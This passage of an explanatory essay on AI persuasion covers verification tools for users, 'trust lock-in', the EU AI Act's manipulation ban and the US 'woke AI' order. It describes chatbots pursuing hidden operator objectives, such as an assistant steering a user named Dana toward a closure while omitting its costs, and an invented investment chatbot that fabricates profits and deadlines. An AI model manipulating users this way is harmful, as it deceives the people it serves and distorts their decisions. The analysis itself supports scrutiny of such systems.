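Such a warning might offer only partial protection, even against a misleading chatbot. If it reduced the effect by the same 28 per cent, a conversation that would have moved someone by 12 points would still move them by almost 9. A specific and true notice would be more useful. If Dana had read that the operator had instructed the assistant to favour the closure, she might have asked about the costs. Neither experiment tested such a notice, and the operators who most need to display one are the least likely to do so.

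### Tools on the user's side

Users could also run their own software to check what other systems tell them. Forethought describes several such tools, most of which exist only as plans or early prototypes.

One tool would highlight misleading rhetoric as people read. It would break a text into its explicit and implied claims, compare them with the works the text cites, look for problems such as emotive language or selective quotation, and mark the most serious ones with a short explanation. A second tool would trace a claim back through its citations to the original data and score the reliability of each step. A third would track how often a politician or commentator had been right.

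The cost per reader depends on how many people share the results. In Forethought's rough calculation, someone reads 30 pages of 20 sentences each in an hour, and the highlighter consults a language model five times per sentence, using 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time. The resulting 3 million tokens would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars at late 2025 prices. Few people would pay that for an hour's reading. But even at $100 an hour, marking up one page would cost about $3.30, which is very little when split among 10,000 readers. A private conversation with a chatbot has only one reader, so the tools would cost the most per reader there, where hidden objectives are also hardest to find.

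Tracing claims should work well against invented evidence, because a document that a chatbot made up can't be found. Rhetoric highlighting looks less promising, because the detectors in the PUPPET study recognised manipulative tactics but didn't predict which conversations would change people's minds. Neither tool would do much about omissions. Every sentence in both reports on the Mill Street closure has a sound source, and both reports can mislead readers without emotive language.

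The same tools could serve someone else's objective. A highlighter has its own subject model and rules about what to flag. If it flagged exaggerations by opponents of the closure but not those by supporters, readers would get a distorted picture even if every flag were correct. They might also be less careful, since they installed the tool to protect themselves. Forethought warns that someone with an agenda could build an apparently neutral aid to manipulate its users, and that AI will make this easier. Building a good misinformation tracker currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organisations tend to have. As AI takes over more of the development, the main requirement will be computing power, which anyone with money can buy.

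A bad tool could be hard to replace, because people adopt tools they trust and come to trust tools that many others use. Forethought calls this danger *trust lock-in*. An early tool might win trust it doesn't deserve, then keep that trust by recommending itself and criticising its rivals, perhaps only because its maker wants to sell more.

Judgement can reinforce itself in a similar way. Good reasoning tools help people recognise which new tools deserve their trust, so their tools and judgement can improve together. But people who rely on a misleading tool may use it to assess the alternatives and reject the ones that would have corrected them. If this is right, the first widely used tools matter more than later ones, because they influence what people choose next.

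Some of the evidence on chatbots fits this argument. Trust in AI rose after conversations that misled people, and people learned to ignore a consistently wrong chatbot only when someone told them the right answers. But the second result also suggests a limit, because a bad tool's errors will eventually become obvious when people can see what happened, as with a weather forecast or an election prediction. The loop is more dangerous on subjects where nobody ever learns the right answer.

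Forethought proposes letting outsiders inspect how the tools work, so that they can settle disputes about which ones to trust. It would also like organisations without a commercial or political interest to build the tools. Those organisations often lack the money, so it suggests that they test other people's tools instead, which is cheaper.

### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, including some kinds of manipulation. It applies to companies that sell or provide an AI system and to organisations that use one. The main ban on manipulation covers only cases that meet four conditions. The table shows how these conditions apply to Dana's conversation and to an invented financial chatbot.

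| Condition | Dana's assistant | A chatbot that sells a worthless investment |
|---|---|---|
| It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably, since it hides its aim and plays on her fear | Yes, since it invents past profits and a deadline |
| These aim to distort behaviour, or do distort it, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Arguably, since it leaves out the costs | Yes |
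| Someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made | Doubtful, since she would have supported the closure anyway | Yes, the customer buys |
| This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Hard to show | Yes, if the customer loses their savings |

A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

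Under the EU's AI Act, a chatbot that became manipulative through careless training could be illegal, because the company doesn't have to intend the harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 support this reading and mention systems that pick up manipulative techniques during training. The law can therefore cover cases that definitions of manipulation based on intent would miss. The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, and under the Act, ordinary, legal advertising is not manipulation merely because it uses AI. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice gives the final interpretation of the Act.

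The requirement of significant harm excludes most of the influence that persuasion experiments measure. A shift of a few points in someone's opinion on basic income is not a decision, and it causes no harm that a court could easily recognise. It is also difficult to prove that a particular person would have decided differently without the chatbot. Experiments can establish this on average by comparing a group that talked to the chatbot with a group that did not. The ban does cover harm to groups, so such evidence might help, but a regulator would need the company's data or its own experiment to get it.

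The ban has applied since February 2025. Since August of that year, national authorities have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Several countries were late in appointing those authorities. Large fines may make companies careful about obvious cases such as the investment chatbot, but a regulator who suspects a concealed instruction still has to find it, as an auditor does.

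### The American order on "woke AI"

The United States has addressed the problem through federal purchasing rules. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets conditions for the language models federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, which means developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for such judgements or can readily see them.

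Vendors can meet part of this requirement by disclosing information such as the system prompt or their test results. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke the terms, the vendor may have to pay for removing the system. In December 2025 the government also required vendors to measure political bias in the models they sell to it. The order does not apply to public chatbots, but a company may prefer to train one model for all its customers instead of keeping a separate one for the government.

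A supporter of the order can argue that somebody always sets a model's objective, and that without such rules a company nobody elected will set it. Ordinary users can't demand to see a system prompt, but a government that spends large sums can. Stray and colleagues' ratings also give some evidence of the slant criticized in the order, since most of the models they tested pleased liberals more. The exception for judgements that users ask for or can see also fits the evidence on hidden objectives, because it limits the order to concealed advocacy.

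The first objection to the order is that its examples of bias are ideas on which researchers and voters disagree, so the government is taking a side. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology and lists ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism among the things that distort AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that prominent Democrats have accused AI of the opposite fault, reproducing human prejudice against certain groups. A future administration could replace the examples, keep the rest of the order's wording and push models the other way.

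A company that wants a contract might guess which answers would annoy officials and train its model to avoid them without being told to. Users would have no way of knowing why the model avoided those answers, as with the refusals that the Oversight Board found. Political attacks on AI may also influence people without any regulation. When a president calls chatbots "woke", his supporters hear something very similar to the warning that made people in the experiment harder to correct.

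Each argument is right about a different part of the order. A duty to disclose instructions and test results gives people information about whoever set the objective, including the government if it asked for a change. Requiring neutrality means someone must decide which answers are neutral, and if officials decide, the state becomes another party with a target for what people should believe. A government could reduce that risk by requiring vendors to publish how people on each side of a dispute rate their models' answers, without prescribing the answers. It would still have to choose the disputes and decide who counts as a side.
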